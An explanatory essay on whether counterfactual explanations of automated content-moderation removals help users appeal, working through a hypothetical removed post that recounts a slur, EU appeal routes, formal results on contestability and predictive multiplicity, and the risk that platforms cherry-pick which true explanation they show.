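# Can counterfactual explanations of single decisions support appeals against automated content moderation?

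## How a moderation decision is made, explained and appealed

Content moderation is the enforcement of a platform's rules on what its users post. The platform may remove a post, show it to fewer people, or suspend the account behind it, and on the large social networks software now does most of this work. An automated moderation decision is one in which software restricts a post or an account and no person decides the case. Users can appeal, and in the European Union the 2022 Digital Services Act (DSA), which governs online platforms, requires the platform to give reasons. What form those reasons should take is an open question. One candidate from machine learning research is the counterfactual explanation, which describes a change to the input that would have made the system decide differently. For a removed post, it might be "without this word, your post would have stayed up".

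Whether a counterfactual explanation helps someone win an appeal depends partly on how the platform decided to remove the post and on who reviews it again.

### From post to removal

In a hypothetical case, a stranger at a bus stop shouts a slur at a woman. Later that day she writes on a social network that a man called her this word while she waited for the bus, and she spells the word out. The platform's rules forbid using slurs as insults but allow users to recount abuse, which is all her post does.

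Platforms first check a new post like hers against a store of items they have already found to break the rules. According to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), Facebook does this for links, text, images, audio and video, and typically removes exact or nearly identical copies. Nobody has posted her sentence before, so there is no match.

The post then goes to a classifier, a model that engineers have trained on many posts already labelled as violating or harmless. The classifier gives each new post a score, here between 0 and 1, and the platform removes posts that score above a threshold it has chosen. Her post scores 0.91 and the threshold is 0.80, so the platform removes it without human review. A lower threshold would catch more abuse but also remove more innocent posts. Facebook's systems can also demote a post, which leaves it online but reduces its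 reach, or send it to a human reviewer. Any such system makes a significant number of mistakes. In its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025*, Meta estimated that about one in ten of the items it removed from Facebook and Instagram had not broken its rules.

A growing share of posts now goes to a large language model (LLM), the kind of model that runs chatbots. A platform can give an LLM the written policy together with the post and ask for a verdict, whereas a classifier has only the labels from its training. In 2025 Meta reported that LLMs were starting to outperform people in some policy areas, and it was using them to clear posts that it was highly confident broke no rules, according to the American public radio station WYSU (2025). Meta (2026), in *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI*, announced that more advanced systems would take over much of its enforcement over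 the next few years and that it would rely less on outside contractors. These systems run on LLMs, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, which draws on the Financial Times, reports that LLMs have already replaced half of human review requests and that the goal is nine in ten moderation tasks for some types of content by the end of 2026.

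The move could help or hurt a post like the one from the bus stop. A model that works from the written rule at least has access to its exception for reporting abuse. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions externally, hopes for fewer wrongful removals and better explanations to users. Its *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) also lists risks, including invented content, bias, and trouble with sarcasm, humour and coded language. In bdnews24.com's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), a summary of reporting by the Guardian, Meta employees describe tools that miss nuance, especially outside English, and quickly remove legitimate posts. A company spokesperson answered that the newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and catch 10% more violations. Both accounts can be true,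 because the average covers every kind of post, and posts that quote a slur to complain about it may be a small share of them.

Human involvement varies widely by type of violation. In the first half of 2025, Facebook removed 23.8 million pieces of non-advertising content in the EU, and automation accounted for 19.3 million of them, or 81%. More than half of these automated removals were spam. Automation accounted for just under half of removals for hateful conduct (453,083 of 923,388), the category that would cover the bus stop post, and 11% of those for violence and incitement. These figures predate the 2026 shift to LLMs. TikTok relies more heavily on software. It removed about 104 million uploads in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them automatically and without human review, according to the trade news site Social Media Today's coverage of the company's latest DSA report.

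### From notice to court

After the removal, the platform sends the user a notice, which the DSA calls a statement of reasons. A copy without personal data goes into the European Commission's public Transparency Database. One entry, *Statement of reason details*, concerns a video from May 2026. The platform lists what its rule on misinformation covers, including hoaxes and misleading AI-generated content, and then says, "We have detected this policy violation using automated measures." In the same form, the woman's notice would include the rule on slurs and a statement that software found the violation. A counterfactual explanation would add a sentence about her own post.

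Her first remedy is an internal complaint, an appeal to the platform itself. *User Appeals*, from the Trust & Safety Professional Association, describes the usual arrangements. Platforms with many appeals tend to put a link in the notice, so that the complaint is tied to the right decision. Some then ask only for a click. Others provide a text box, which makes more work for reviewers and attracts some abusive or misleading messages. If she has only a button, she cannot point to the rule that allows her post, so she cannot use even a good explanation in her appeal. Where there is a text box, many people still leave it empty because they find it hard to write a convincing argument and doubt that anyone will act on it.

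Platforms commonly use the same tools and structures for appeals as for the original review, and some deliberately give the reviewer little or no extra information so that the two stages don't keep undoing each other's decisions. As TSPA points out, this means a fault in the original process can recur on appeal. Other platforms add context from the user, the history of the account and any change in policy since the removal. Platforms rely less on automation for appeals than for first decisions, and often use it only to sort the queue, settle cases with the least effect on users, and turn away people who have abused the system. Meta says that people will keep a key role in its most critical decisions, but its two examples, appeals against disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement, are both more serious than the removal of one post.

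If the complaint fails, or if she would rather not start there, she can go to an out-of-court dispute body, a certified independent organisation whose decision does not bind the platform. The European Commission's *The Digital Services Act* recommends this route as faster and cheaper than going to court, which is the last resort. Many users win without going that far. By the Commission's count, platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users have appealed internally since the DSA took effect. The same count shows that platforms took 99% of their moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 to enforce their own terms and conditions, so an appellant usually has to show that her post complies with the platform's rules rather than with the law.

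### What a counterfactual explanation is

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gave the idea the form most researchers now use. Its standard example is a bank that turns down a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 and tells her that she would have got the loan with £45,000. In general, the explanation names some variables and their actual values, gives other values for them, and states what score the system would then have returned with everything else unchanged. It describes how the decision depended on facts outside the model without revealing the model's inner workings, which the applicant does not need to know.

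Many such statements are true of any one decision: a different job might have got her the loan too. Wachter and colleagues therefore look for the smallest change that produces the other result, and they turn this into a search problem:

$$\min_{x'} \; \Big[\, d(x_i, x') + \lambda\,\big(f_w(x') - y'\big)^2 \,\Big]$$

Here $x_i$ is the original input, the application as the bank received it, and $x'$ is the altered version we are looking for. The function $f_w$ is the trained model. Its weights $w$, the numbers set in training, stay fixed while the input changes. The target $y'$ is the output the person wanted. The squared term $(f_w(x') - y')^2$ is a prediction loss, which measures how far the model's output on the altered input is from the target, and $d(x_i, x')$ measures how far the altered input is from the original. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. With a small $\lambda$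 the search stays close to the original and may never reach the target, so in practice we solve for $x'$, raise $\lambda$ and solve again until the output is close enough.

The result then depends almost entirely on $d$, the measure of distance. For tables of numbers, Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each variable by that variable's typical spread in the data and adding these up. This makes a change of a given size count for less in a variable that differs widely from person to person. The search also tends to alter only a few variables, which makes the result easy to put into words. They offer this measure as a first choice, to be adapted to the task.

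Posts need an adaptation of this kind because a sentence is not a row of numbers. One simple measure is the number of words changed. Wachter and colleagues mention an earlier method of this type, by David Martens and Foster Provost, which deletes words from a web page until a classifier stops labelling it "adult". They also warn that a nearby input is of little use unless it could really occur. For text, that means a sentence somebody might write.

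The bus stop post passes that test easily. Replacing the slur with "a name", so that the post says the man at the bus stop called her a name, lowers the classifier's score from 0.91 to 0.35, far below the threshold of 0.80. In the formula, $x_i$ is the post she wrote, $x'$ is the version with "a name", and the distance between them is one substitution. The platform could tell her, "If you had written 'a name' instead of this word, your post would have stayed up."

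Wachter and colleagues expected statements like this to help people understand a decision, contest it, and learn what to change to get a better result next time. They noted that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to contest certain automated decisions but does not require anyone to tell them which data mattered, so a person with a large file would have to check all of it for errors. A counterfactual narrows the search. An applicant who learns that her application failed because of low income can check the income the bank had on record and object if the figure is wrong.

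If a person decides an appeal afresh and disregards everything the algorithm suggested, an explanation of the original decision may be informative but will have no practical effect on the new one. The explanation becomes useful when the algorithm's assessment still carries weight in the review. Many moderation appeals probably fall somewhere in between, with a person looking at the post again using the same tools as the first review.

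### Appealing the removal or rewriting the post

The woman at the bus stop can use her counterfactual in two ways. She can appeal, arguing that the removal was wrong and that the platform should reverse it, which is contestation. Or she can accept the removal as valid and post again with "a name" in place of the slur, so that the next decision comes out differently, which is recourse.

In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026), Huang and Grote, two philosophers who work on machine learning, treat recourse and contestation as separate purposes that need different information. Recourse is cooperative and concerns future decisions. A rejected job applicant who learns that one more internship would have got her an interview trusts the system and looks for one. Contestation concerns a past decision and is adversarial, because the person suspects an error and the institution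 may have reasons not to help her find it. The useful counterfactuals also tend to differ. To contest a hiring decision, an applicant wants to know whether a different race or sex would have changed the result, which she cannot act on as advice. To do better next time, she needs to know about things she can change.

In moderation, helping people contest a decision is harder to tell apart from helping them adapt to it, because words are easy to change. "Use 'a name' instead" is good advice for getting a post past the classifier, but it asks the user to give up the word she wanted people to know about, even though the rules let her use it. Wachter and colleagues claim that counterfactuals help people both contest decisions and adapt to them, so a platform could present rewriting tips as support for appeals.

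Huang and Grote also distinguish two standards for the information. It meets a triggering standard if it is enough to have the decision reviewed, and an overturn standard if it is enough to have the decision reversed. They adopt the triggering standard for their own account, which makes sense for a bank or an employer that would otherwise not look at the file again. On a platform where one click starts a review, the user can get a review without an explanation, but she still needs something that would persuade the reviewer.

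The loan applicant could check the bank's figure against her payslips, but here nobody disputes what the post contains. The woman already knew that she had quoted a slur. The explanation adds only that the classifier's score drops from 0.91 to 0.35 without it. The rules allow users to report abuse, but this information doesn't seem to help her show that her post did so.

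## What a single counterfactual can prove about a decision

The woman at the bus stop wants the platform to undo a mistake. Her counterfactual identifies the word that triggered the removal, but it doesn't show whether the removal was a mistake. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, separates the question "Why this decision?" from "Was it correct?" Someone told that her risk score was 0.73 knows something about why a system turned her down, but she cannot check the number or show that it is wrong.

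Recent work in philosophy and computer science has examined how much knowing why a decision was made helps to determine whether it was correct. It helps less than much of the research on explanations assumes. The main exception is when the decision depended on something the decision-maker should not have considered.

### From explanation to error

A description of a model does not establish whether the model is sound. Selbst and Barocas (2018) argue in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* that people judge this by intuition. In one of their examples, a model that predicted complications from pneumonia treated asthma as a sign of a lower risk of death. Anyone who knows a little about asthma can see that something has gone wrong. The pattern in the data was real, because patients with asthma watched their breathing, came to hospital sooner and got faster treatment there. But the explanation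 showed only that asthma lowered the predicted risk, and readers needed their own medical knowledge to recognize the error.

The method works when the feature is familiar and the story is obvious. Had the model tied pneumonia deaths to skin cancer instead, nobody would have known what to make of it. People are also good at inventing stories. Selbst and Barocas discuss an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. While writing, they found that they disagreed about which animal had been standing in the snow, so the opposite story would have convinced them equally well. Machine learning is also most valuable when it finds patterns that people would not guess, and intuition is least reliable for judging those patterns.

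They were already sceptical about counterfactuals in particular. They point out that Wachter and colleagues' one example of a contested decision, in which an applicant checks her recorded income, depends on inaccurate or missing data. The counterfactual would not help her catch the model drawing a bad inference from the correct figure.

### Three versions of the same decision

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) formalise this scepticism as theorems in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. They first distinguish a system's decision from two standards for judging it, both drawn from the decision-maker's own aims.

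Take a school that wants to fail students who cheated in an exam. Let $y = 1$ for a student who cheated and $y = 0$ for one who did not. The normatively correct decision $d^*$ matches the facts:

$$d^* = y$$

The school cannot observe cheating directly. It has features $x$, such as the answers a student handed in, and it must choose how sure it wants to be before it fails anyone. That choice is a threshold $\tau$, and any threshold below certainty accepts some false accusations. If $p(x)$ is the true probability that a student with features $x$ cheated, the epistemically correct decision is

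$$d(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } p(x) > \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The school does not know $p$ either. It has a model's estimate $\hat p$ and the features on record, $\tilde x$, which may contain errors. The actual decision is

$$\hat d(\tilde x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat p(\tilde x) > \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A decision is normatively contestable when $\hat d$ differs from $d^*$, and epistemically contestable when $\hat d$ differs from $d(x)$.

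The two standards can disagree, as the bus stop post shows. Freiesleben and colleagues write about loans, job applications and exams, so applying their terms to a removed post extends their paper. Suppose the classifier's score is exactly right, so that ninety-one of every hundred posts it can't distinguish from hers break the rule. The platform's threshold is 0.80, so it removes all hundred. Given the risk of error the platform has accepted, all hundred removals are epistemically correct, but nine are normatively incorrect. If her post is one of the nine, she has a good appeal even though the classifier worked as its makers intended.

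Freiesleben and colleagues also define two weaker levels that concern a case's neighbourhood, meaning all inputs within a small distance $\epsilon$ of it.

| Level | What is wrong | What can show it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision does not match the facts | Overruling evidence |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision does not match what the person's features warrant | Wrong feature values, predictive multiplicity |
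| Somewhere contestability | The system would decide some nearby case wrongly | A counterfactual, together with a sound intuition that similar cases deserve the same decision |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The estimated probability for some nearby case is off | A ranking of features by influence, together with a sound intuition about which way a feature should push |

Only the top two rows give a decision-maker a reason to reverse the decision under appeal. The bottom two are weak grounds because nearly every model makes some errors.

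### One of the two decisions is wrong

A counterfactual pairs the real case with a similar, altered one that gets a different decision. To find fault with the pair, we also need the premise that the two cases are so similar that they deserve the same decision. Freiesleben and colleagues call this the continuity rule. They prove (Theorem 1) that if the rule holds for the pair, and the cases are less than $\epsilon$ apart, the decision is somewhere contestable.

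If the system decided the real case wrongly, that decision is the error. If it decided the real case rightly, the altered case deserves the same decision by the continuity rule. But the altered case got the other decision, so the system decided that case wrongly. The proof therefore shows that there is an error in one of the two cases, but not which one.

A person who contests a decision can be right that the model made an error and still have received the correct decision. Suppose each loan applicant is described only by their true chance of repaying, from 0 to 1. The bank means to lend to anyone whose chance is above 0.5, but its model doubles the chance of everyone below that line. An applicant at 0.20 gets an estimate of 0.40 and is correctly rejected, while a similar applicant at 0.26 gets an estimate of 0.52 and wrongly receives a loan. (The paper prints 0.25 for the second applicant,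 but doubling that gives exactly 0.5, which still earns a rejection, so this example uses 0.26.) If the first applicant complains that someone almost identical got a loan, she is right that the model made an error, but the bank can correct it by rejecting him too.

Freiesleben and colleagues also produced a conflict of this kind with real data. They trained a decision tree, a model that sorts cases by asking yes-or-no questions, on 1,000 German credit records. The tree rejected an applicant who asked for 1,344 but would have accepted the same person asking for 1,382. Asking for 38 more should not make anyone a better risk, so the tree is clearly unreliable near this case. It classified about 68% of the test cases correctly, while approving everybody would have been correct for about 70%. Even so, the counterfactual does not establish that the applicant would have repaid.

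Other popular explanation methods can prove no more than a counterfactual does. LIME estimates how strongly each feature pushed the score up or down near a given case, and for text it typically highlights words. Even with a sound intuition about which way a feature should push the score, a reader can conclude from a LIME result only that the model gives a wrong probability for some nearby case. Anchors looks for a set of features sufficient to determine the decision, and its results can prove as much as a counterfactual.

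With the bus stop post, the problem arises earlier, at the continuity rule. The version with the slur and the version with "a name" differ by one word, so a measure that counts words rates them as similar. But under a rule about slurs, that one word matters. Freiesleben and colleagues describe two loan applicants who differ only in age, one 17 and the other 18, and a bank that rightly lends only to the adult. Similarly, if the man at the bus stop had posted the slur as an insult, the platform would have been right to remove it and leave up a milder version. Similar wording therefore does not prove that two posts deserve the same treatment.

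Her two versions do deserve the same treatment, because the rules let her recount the abuse in either wording. But she can establish this only by showing that the exception covers her post, which is enough to win the appeal without the counterfactual.

### Evidence strong enough to reverse a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues name three kinds of evidence that can do what a counterfactual cannot.

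The simplest ground for contesting a decision is a wrong feature value. Suppose an applicant can prove that her income is higher than the bank's record shows, and that the model would have approved her at the true figure. The bank then has to reverse the decision or cast doubt on its own model. Theorem 5 states this formally. If the model's decisions are epistemically correct and the corrected input flips the outcome, the original decision is epistemically contestable. A counterfactual can show that the corrected input would change the decision, but the applicant needs other evidence, such as a payslip, to prove that the record is wrong.

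Predictive multiplicity occurs when models with about the same accuracy decide some individual cases differently. Training a model involves many choices that nobody can fully justify, including the random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of training, and different choices produce such models. If there is no good reason to prefer the model the platform deployed, its decision deserves less weight in cases where the other models disagree.

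Suppose the platform trains 20 equally good classifiers and runs the bus stop post through all of them. Seven keep it and 13 remove it. If keeping the post is correct, 13 of the 20 are wrong. If removing it is correct, seven are. We don't know which is correct, but at least seven are wrong in either case. Theorem 4 states this as a lower bound on the chance of error:

$$P(\hat d \neq d) \;\geq\; \min\{P(\hat d = 1),\; P(\hat d = 0)\}$$

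For her post the estimate is $\min\{13/20,\; 7/20\} = 0.35$.

The 0.35 is a probability over all the models that the platform's training process might have produced, not the probability that this particular removal was wrong. The theorem assumes that the input is recorded correctly and that the alternative models are random draws from the same process, so nobody may pick the seven because they would keep her post. With only 20 draws the estimate is rough, and on average it is slightly too low. The bound can never exceed one half, because it is the smaller of two shares that add up to one, so multiplicity alone can never show that an error is more likely than not. A reviewer could see that 13 of the 20 models remove the post and fairly conclude that the removal should stand. The 0.35 is a strong reason to have a person look at the post again but not enough to restore it, which makes it weaker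 evidence than its place in the second row of the table suggests.

Disagreement of this kind does occur in moderation. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) trained a toxicity classifier 40 times, changing only the random seed, and kept the 35 versions that performed about as well as a published reference model. The 35 models did not all agree on 34% of the test texts, but one model differing from the rest was enough for a text to count. Any two of the models disagreed on about 8% of texts. Where there was disagreement, the typical split was 14% against 86%, which would give a bound of 0.14. The bus stop post, at seven against 13, would be unusually contested.

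More troubling, human annotators had been unanimous on some of the disputed texts. Gomez and colleagues also stress that a user cannot discover any of this by probing the deployed model, because multiplicity appears only when somebody compares several models. She would need the platform to run the comparison and share the result.

These were small models by today's standards, and the test sets were deliberately hard. More recent systems may disagree less. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tests current general-purpose models on a platform's policy and reports that the best were largely consistent with one another, whether they worked from written instructions or from examples. Weaker models still diverged. Given the policy of the social network Bluesky, one specialised safety model flagged 34% of randomly chosen posts and a general-purpose one flagged 7%. That gap is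 not predictive multiplicity, because the two models are not equally good. Agreement between models also doesn't show that their decisions are correct. If every good model overreacts to quoted slurs, all 20 classifiers will wrongly remove the woman's post and the bound will be zero.

The third kind is overruling evidence, which is what her appeal needs. The person accepts that the decision may have been reasonable given the features the system used, but presents facts it did not consider. For example, a student accused of cheating shows her professor her drafts, notes and the file's version history. Freiesleben and colleagues base this on the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's principle that beliefs should take account of all the available evidence. They also prove (Theorem 6) that a decision-maker who uses the extra facts optimally will on average make no more normative errors than one who ignores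 them, and usually fewer. The theorem concerns averages and optimal predictors, so it supports a policy of listening to people but does not guarantee that any one person is right.

It also shifts the explaining to the applicant, who has to argue why a letter from a future employer should count because the bank has no model of how such a letter affects repayment. An appeal over the bus stop post needs the same kind of argument, that the woman is reporting what the man said and the rule allows that. The counterfactual "Without this word, your post would have stayed up" doesn't supply any part of that argument.

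Her situation is common. Philosophers distinguish using a word from mentioning it, and *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) cites researchers who listed mentions of toxic phrases as a class of false positives in 2018. Their example was a comment by someone who had deleted another comment for calling a group dumb. Platforms allow such posts in their rules. TikTok's harassment policy, for instance, exempts counterspeech that does not itself harass anyone.

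There is some evidence that people who challenge algorithmic decisions in court win more often when they can find out about the system. Stewart collected 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025. Among those that had ended, people who had obtained at least some evidence about the system won 101 of 109, and people who had obtained none won one of 11. As Stewart says, much of this gap must come from selection, since people with strong cases and good lawyers are more likely to obtain evidence. A single researcher also did all the coding, and 11 cases are very few. In the six disputes with platforms, the claimants had full access to the evidence but lost every case, because Section 230, a US statute, shields platforms from liability.

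### When the changed feature should not have counted

Huang and Grote find one situation in which counterfactuals, which have so far looked nearly useless for contesting a decision, are useful. Their triggering standard requires only a serious possibility of error, whereas the theorems concern the overturn standard. Huang and Grote then test counterfactuals on three kinds of bad decision.

A single counterfactual can help prove discrimination. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for low-skilled service jobs, and the hiring software rejected him after a personality test. The relevant counterfactual is that he would have got an interview with a better test score. If that is false, it is hard to see how he has a case. If it is true, he still has to show that his illness lowered the score and that the illness has little to do with the job. In other cases, the counterfactual may be enough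 on its own. An example is "If you had been white, you would have been offered an interview", because race is an inadmissible feature, one that law or accepted norms forbid the employer to consider.

Huang and Grote argue that a person contesting a decision need not rely on the smallest change that would have flipped the outcome. In their example, a job applicant named Kenji would have been hired with one more year of experience, which is the nearest alternative by the software's measure. He would also have been hired if he were white. They argue that he may rely on the second fact, provided the outcome depends on race robustly enough to justify a review. However, an applicant may not be told the counterfactual he needs.

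Theorem 1 does not rule out a complaint of discrimination, because when two applicants differ only in race and get different answers, the unequal treatment is wrong regardless of which answer was mistaken. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately set such ethical grounds aside and consider only whether a decision was accurate. The two papers are therefore compatible, even though one sounds far more hopeful about counterfactuals.

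Suppose a man writes that he is gay and loves a certain bar, and a platform removes the post. A counterfactual explanation shows that the post would have stayed up if he had written "straight" instead of "gay". No rule forbids naming one's sexual orientation, so the word should not have affected the decision, and the counterfactual gives him a strong reason to demand a review. He also has a good chance of reversal, because a reviewer who reads the post will find nothing in it that breaks the rules.

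If a platform removes a post that insults one religion but would have left up the same insult to another, the author has proof of unequal treatment, but the platform can respond by removing both kinds of post. A counterfactual in which an inadmissible feature changes the outcome shows that something is wrong with the system, but whether this post should be restored still depends on its content.

The second kind of bad decision is a failure to generalise, where a pattern holds for most people but not for this one. In Huang and Grote's example, a hospital model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, is at high risk of chronic fatigue. According to the counterfactual, the prediction would change if he were not vegan. Vegan diets tend to contain less iron, and a lack of iron causes fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder whose patients tend to have too much iron. The counterfactual identifies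 the pattern the model relied on, and he can explain why it doesn't apply to him. If the model is right 95% of the time, he can argue that he is in the other 5%.

The woman at the bus stop is in much the same position as Yaojun. Most posts containing that slur may well be insults, and hers is an exception. But she learns less from the counterfactual, because she could have guessed that the slur led to the removal, while Yaojun might never have guessed that his diet led to the prediction. Both have to supply the decisive fact themselves, and Yaojun needs some medical knowledge to see that it is decisive.

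The third kind is an error in the data. A bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records wrongly show too much debt relative to her income. If she learns that she would have qualified with a ratio below a certain figure, she can work out that her actual ratio is already below it. But the explanation might just as well be about her savings or her job, and then she would learn nothing about the mistake. Huang and Grote propose showing people the data on file and asking whether it is correct, which is simpler and catches every error of this sort.

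### What changes when the case is a post

Both papers discuss loans, jobs, exams and medical predictions, but not moderation. Applying their conclusions to posts is therefore an inference, and the cases differ considerably in two respects.

The woman can read the whole input, so a counterfactual cannot lead her to a discovery like Aisha's. Any remaining data errors lie outside the text, such as a false match with a known banned image, a bad transcription of a video's soundtrack, or a violation wrongly recorded against the account. A counterfactual that varies only the words of the post will not reveal them.

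A counterfactual could still be useful for a long post. Someone whose 2,000-word essay was removed may not know which sentence caused the removal. If she learns that the essay would have stayed up without one quotation in the ninth paragraph, she can focus her appeal on that quotation, though she still has to make the argument.

Overruling evidence is also harder to distinguish from ordinary model error when the classifier reads the whole input. By the formal definition, overruling evidence consists of features the system did not use. But the classifier did process the words "a man called me". If it gave them too little weight, it misjudged features it had, and the removal was, strictly speaking, epistemically incorrect. If the platform had only searched for a banned word, the phrase would be new evidence. The distinction hardly matters for the appeal, since she makes the same argument in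 either case, but it would matter to an engineer deciding what to repair.

Some facts are missing from the text. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) audits how language models treat reclaimed slurs. Under its instructions, the model must pick the context in which a slur appears. The options include a quotation, counterspeech and the "recollection of a time a slur was used", which would fit the bus stop post well. The model must also consider who the "assumed speaker" is, and it has to assume this because a short post seldom identifies the speaker. An appellant knows who is speaking, and can say so if the platform gives her a text box.

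The other difference concerns what "correct" means. In lending, $y$ is whether the borrower will repay. Nobody can observe that on the day of the decision, which is why Freiesleben and colleagues say that overruling evidence is often as close as anyone can get to normative correctness. In moderation, $y$ is whether the post breaks the rule, which a reviewer can judge right away by reading both. When the rule is clear, this makes an appeal easier to decide than it would be at a bank.

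A decision is harder to judge when the rule is unclear, because no later event will settle who was right. Suppose the policy allows users to "condemn" slurs, and the woman reported the word without adding that it was vile. Whether she condemned it depends on what the platform means by "condemn", and people disagree about such things. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) reports a small validation study in which judges agreed less on the criterion about the author's stance and endorsement than on one of the others. On one criterion, most of the language models' errors were false positives, which the paper attributes to overreaction to surface-level signals, and a quoted slur is a very strong surface signal.

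An unsettled rule also weakens the formal results. The proof of Theorem 4 assumes that there is one correct decision, which some of the 20 classifiers get wrong. If the rule has two reasonable readings, seven models may be applying one and 13 the other, in which case the 0.35 measures vagueness in the rule, not error in the models. It also matters whose reading counts. Freiesleben and colleagues hold decision-makers to their own principles. A bank cannot redefine repayment to defend a decision, but a platform wrote its own rule and can say that it always meant something stricter. An outside reviewer who insists on the published wording provides some protection against that.

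A comparison that kept the slur and changed how the sentence uses it would help the woman more than the platform's comparison, which changed the slur and kept the rest. Suppose the post were rewritten so that the man uses it to shout the slur at her, and the classifier scored this version 0.93. The platform would remove both posts, although its rule forbids the insult and allows the report. A reviewer who saw this score next to the original 0.91 would have good reason to think that the classifier barely responds to the distinction on which the case depends, and to give its verdict little weight. But a search for the smallest change that reverses the decision would never return this pair, because the decision stays the same.

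## Who chooses the counterfactual, and the risk of gaming

The woman would get the comparison with the insult only if somebody asked for it. If platforms gave counterfactual explanations, they would also choose which ones a user sees, and there are many true ones for any single removal.

### Three true explanations of one removal

Suppose the post reads "A man called me X while I waited for the bus", with the slur in place of X. Each change in this table would have lowered its score from 0.91 to below the threshold of 0.80.

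| Change | New score | Use in an appeal |
|---|---|---|
| "a name" replaces the slur | 0.35 | None. She knew the slur was there. |
| Only "I waited for the bus" remains | 0.02 | None. The post no longer mentions the abuse. |
| She adds "I am reporting what he said" | 0.62 | The slur stays up once the post carries a label. |

The last one gives her grounds for an appeal. Her post is a report even without the label, and the platform's rule allows reports with or without one, so both versions should get the same decision. The platform could defend the removal only by saying that the labelled version should also come down, which its own rule forbids, or that the unlabelled one isn't a report, which a reviewer can check by reading it. But the label adds six words, while the edit that uses "a name" replaces only one, so a system that returns the smallest change will give her the useless explanation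 even if no one intends it.

Wachter and colleagues suggested that a diverse set of counterfactuals would often be more informative than the single closest one. The difficulty is that there are so many. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) used a common type of model on a public German credit dataset with 20 features per person, and found more than 100 counterfactuals for every person. A short post can have even more. Her post has eleven words, so there are $2^{11} - 1 = 2{,}047$ ways to delete at least one, and 1,024 of these delete the slur. Most leave something nobody would write, but a platform would still have plenty of readable versions to pick from.

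### Why checking every suspect feature gets expensive

Huang and Grote show why the list would grow quickly if a platform had to disclose every counterfactual that could reveal discrimination. A hiring model might reject a woman who is not white and still reject her if she were white or if she were a man, but accept her if she were a white man. Checking race and sex separately would find nothing wrong, so ruling out discrimination requires checking the combination too.

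With $n$ suspect features and one alternative value for each, the number of altered versions is

$$2^n - 1$$

because each feature either changes or stays as it was, and we leave out the case where nothing changes. Two features give three versions and ten give 1,023. Real features often have several alternatives. Take the man from the previous section whose post said that he was gay and loved a certain bar. If he suspects that the classifier reacts to sexual orientation, gender, religion or dialect, and each has three alternatives, there are $4^4 - 1 = 255$ versions to test.

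A computer can score 255 short posts in moments, so for text, machine time is less of a problem than Huang and Grote's worry about cost might suggest. It is harder to decide which features are suspect and to get anyone to read the results. The right counterfactuals to select also differ from person to person. Hiring software rejected Kyle Behm after a personality test, but he had job reports showing that his bipolar disorder did not affect his work. A counterfactual that would help him would be much less useful to an applicant without such reports.

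### When the platform picks

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024) warn in *Explanation Hacking* that giving people feasible, actionable explanations invites abuse, because a decision-maker can choose whichever true counterfactual suits it. The term "explanation hacking" recalls p-hacking, in which a researcher runs many analyses and reports the one that gave a significant result. The man with the removed post might learn that it would have stayed up without the name of the bar. That could be true, but he would never find out that replacing "gay" with "straight" would also have saved it.

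Sullivan and Kasirzadeh think explanations should aim at understanding instead. Huang and Grote doubt that this is enough for someone contesting a decision. The employer would have hired Kenji if he had been white, but an account of the main reason for the decision could leave out that fact, which gives him grounds to complain.

Bordt and colleagues attribute the problem to a conflict of interest. An engineer debugging her own model wants an informative explanation, but a bank that expects a rejected customer to use the explanation against it has a reason to prefer one she can't use. An outsider can't insist on the correct explanation either, because there isn't a single correct one for a complicated model. The provider can choose the explanation method, its settings, the data people are compared with, and the model itself. In one test by Bordt and colleagues, fewer than half of the counterfactuals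 that worked for one credit model also worked for a different kind of model that had made the same decision about the same person.

An honest provider has to make these choices too. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) describes two lenders with different training data. One treats $5,000 of extra income as equal to an extra year of employment, and the other uses $10,000. They could therefore give the same applicant different "smallest" changes, and neither rate reflects how hard the changes would be for her. Methods that look for the easiest changes can also hide the role of traits people can't change, such as race. Barocas and colleagues want the law to make decision-makers at least disclose how they generate explanations.

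Disclosure alone may not stop a determined provider. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, define an explanation as cherry-picked if it does not rank first under the provider's real criterion. In their example, a lender rejects a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. Two of the changes that would have got her the loan are:

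- an income of €28,000 and being a man (two features changed)
- an income of €26,000, a permanent job and being 31 (three features changed)

If the lender prefers explanations with fewer changes, it should give her the one that mentions sex. But the lender could look at the list first and then announce that it ranks explanations by distance, with each feature rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The explanation that mentions sex is then at a distance of 1.044 and the harmless one at 1.025, so the harmless one ranks first. Distance is a respectable measure, and an auditor who sees only the announced criterion will find that the lender followed it.

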